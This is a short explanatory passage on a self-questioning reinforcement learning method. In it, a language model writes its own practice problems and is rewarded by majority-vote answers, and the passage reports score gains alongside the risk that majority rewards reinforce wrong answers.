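The self-questioning method of Chen and colleagues used continuous reinforcement learning instead of separate rounds and had no human answers to select by. Besides the gains in arithmetic and algebra, a 3-billion-parameter model's score on competition programming problems rose from 32.0% to 39.1%. The practice questions the model wrote also became harder, starting with sums such as 563 + 247 − 189 and including multiplication and division by the tenth training step.

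These gains show that a model can improve for a while without outside correction. But if a model gives the same answer to an arithmetic question 60% of the time, rewarding the majority answer pushes it towards giving that answer every time, whether it is right or wrong.
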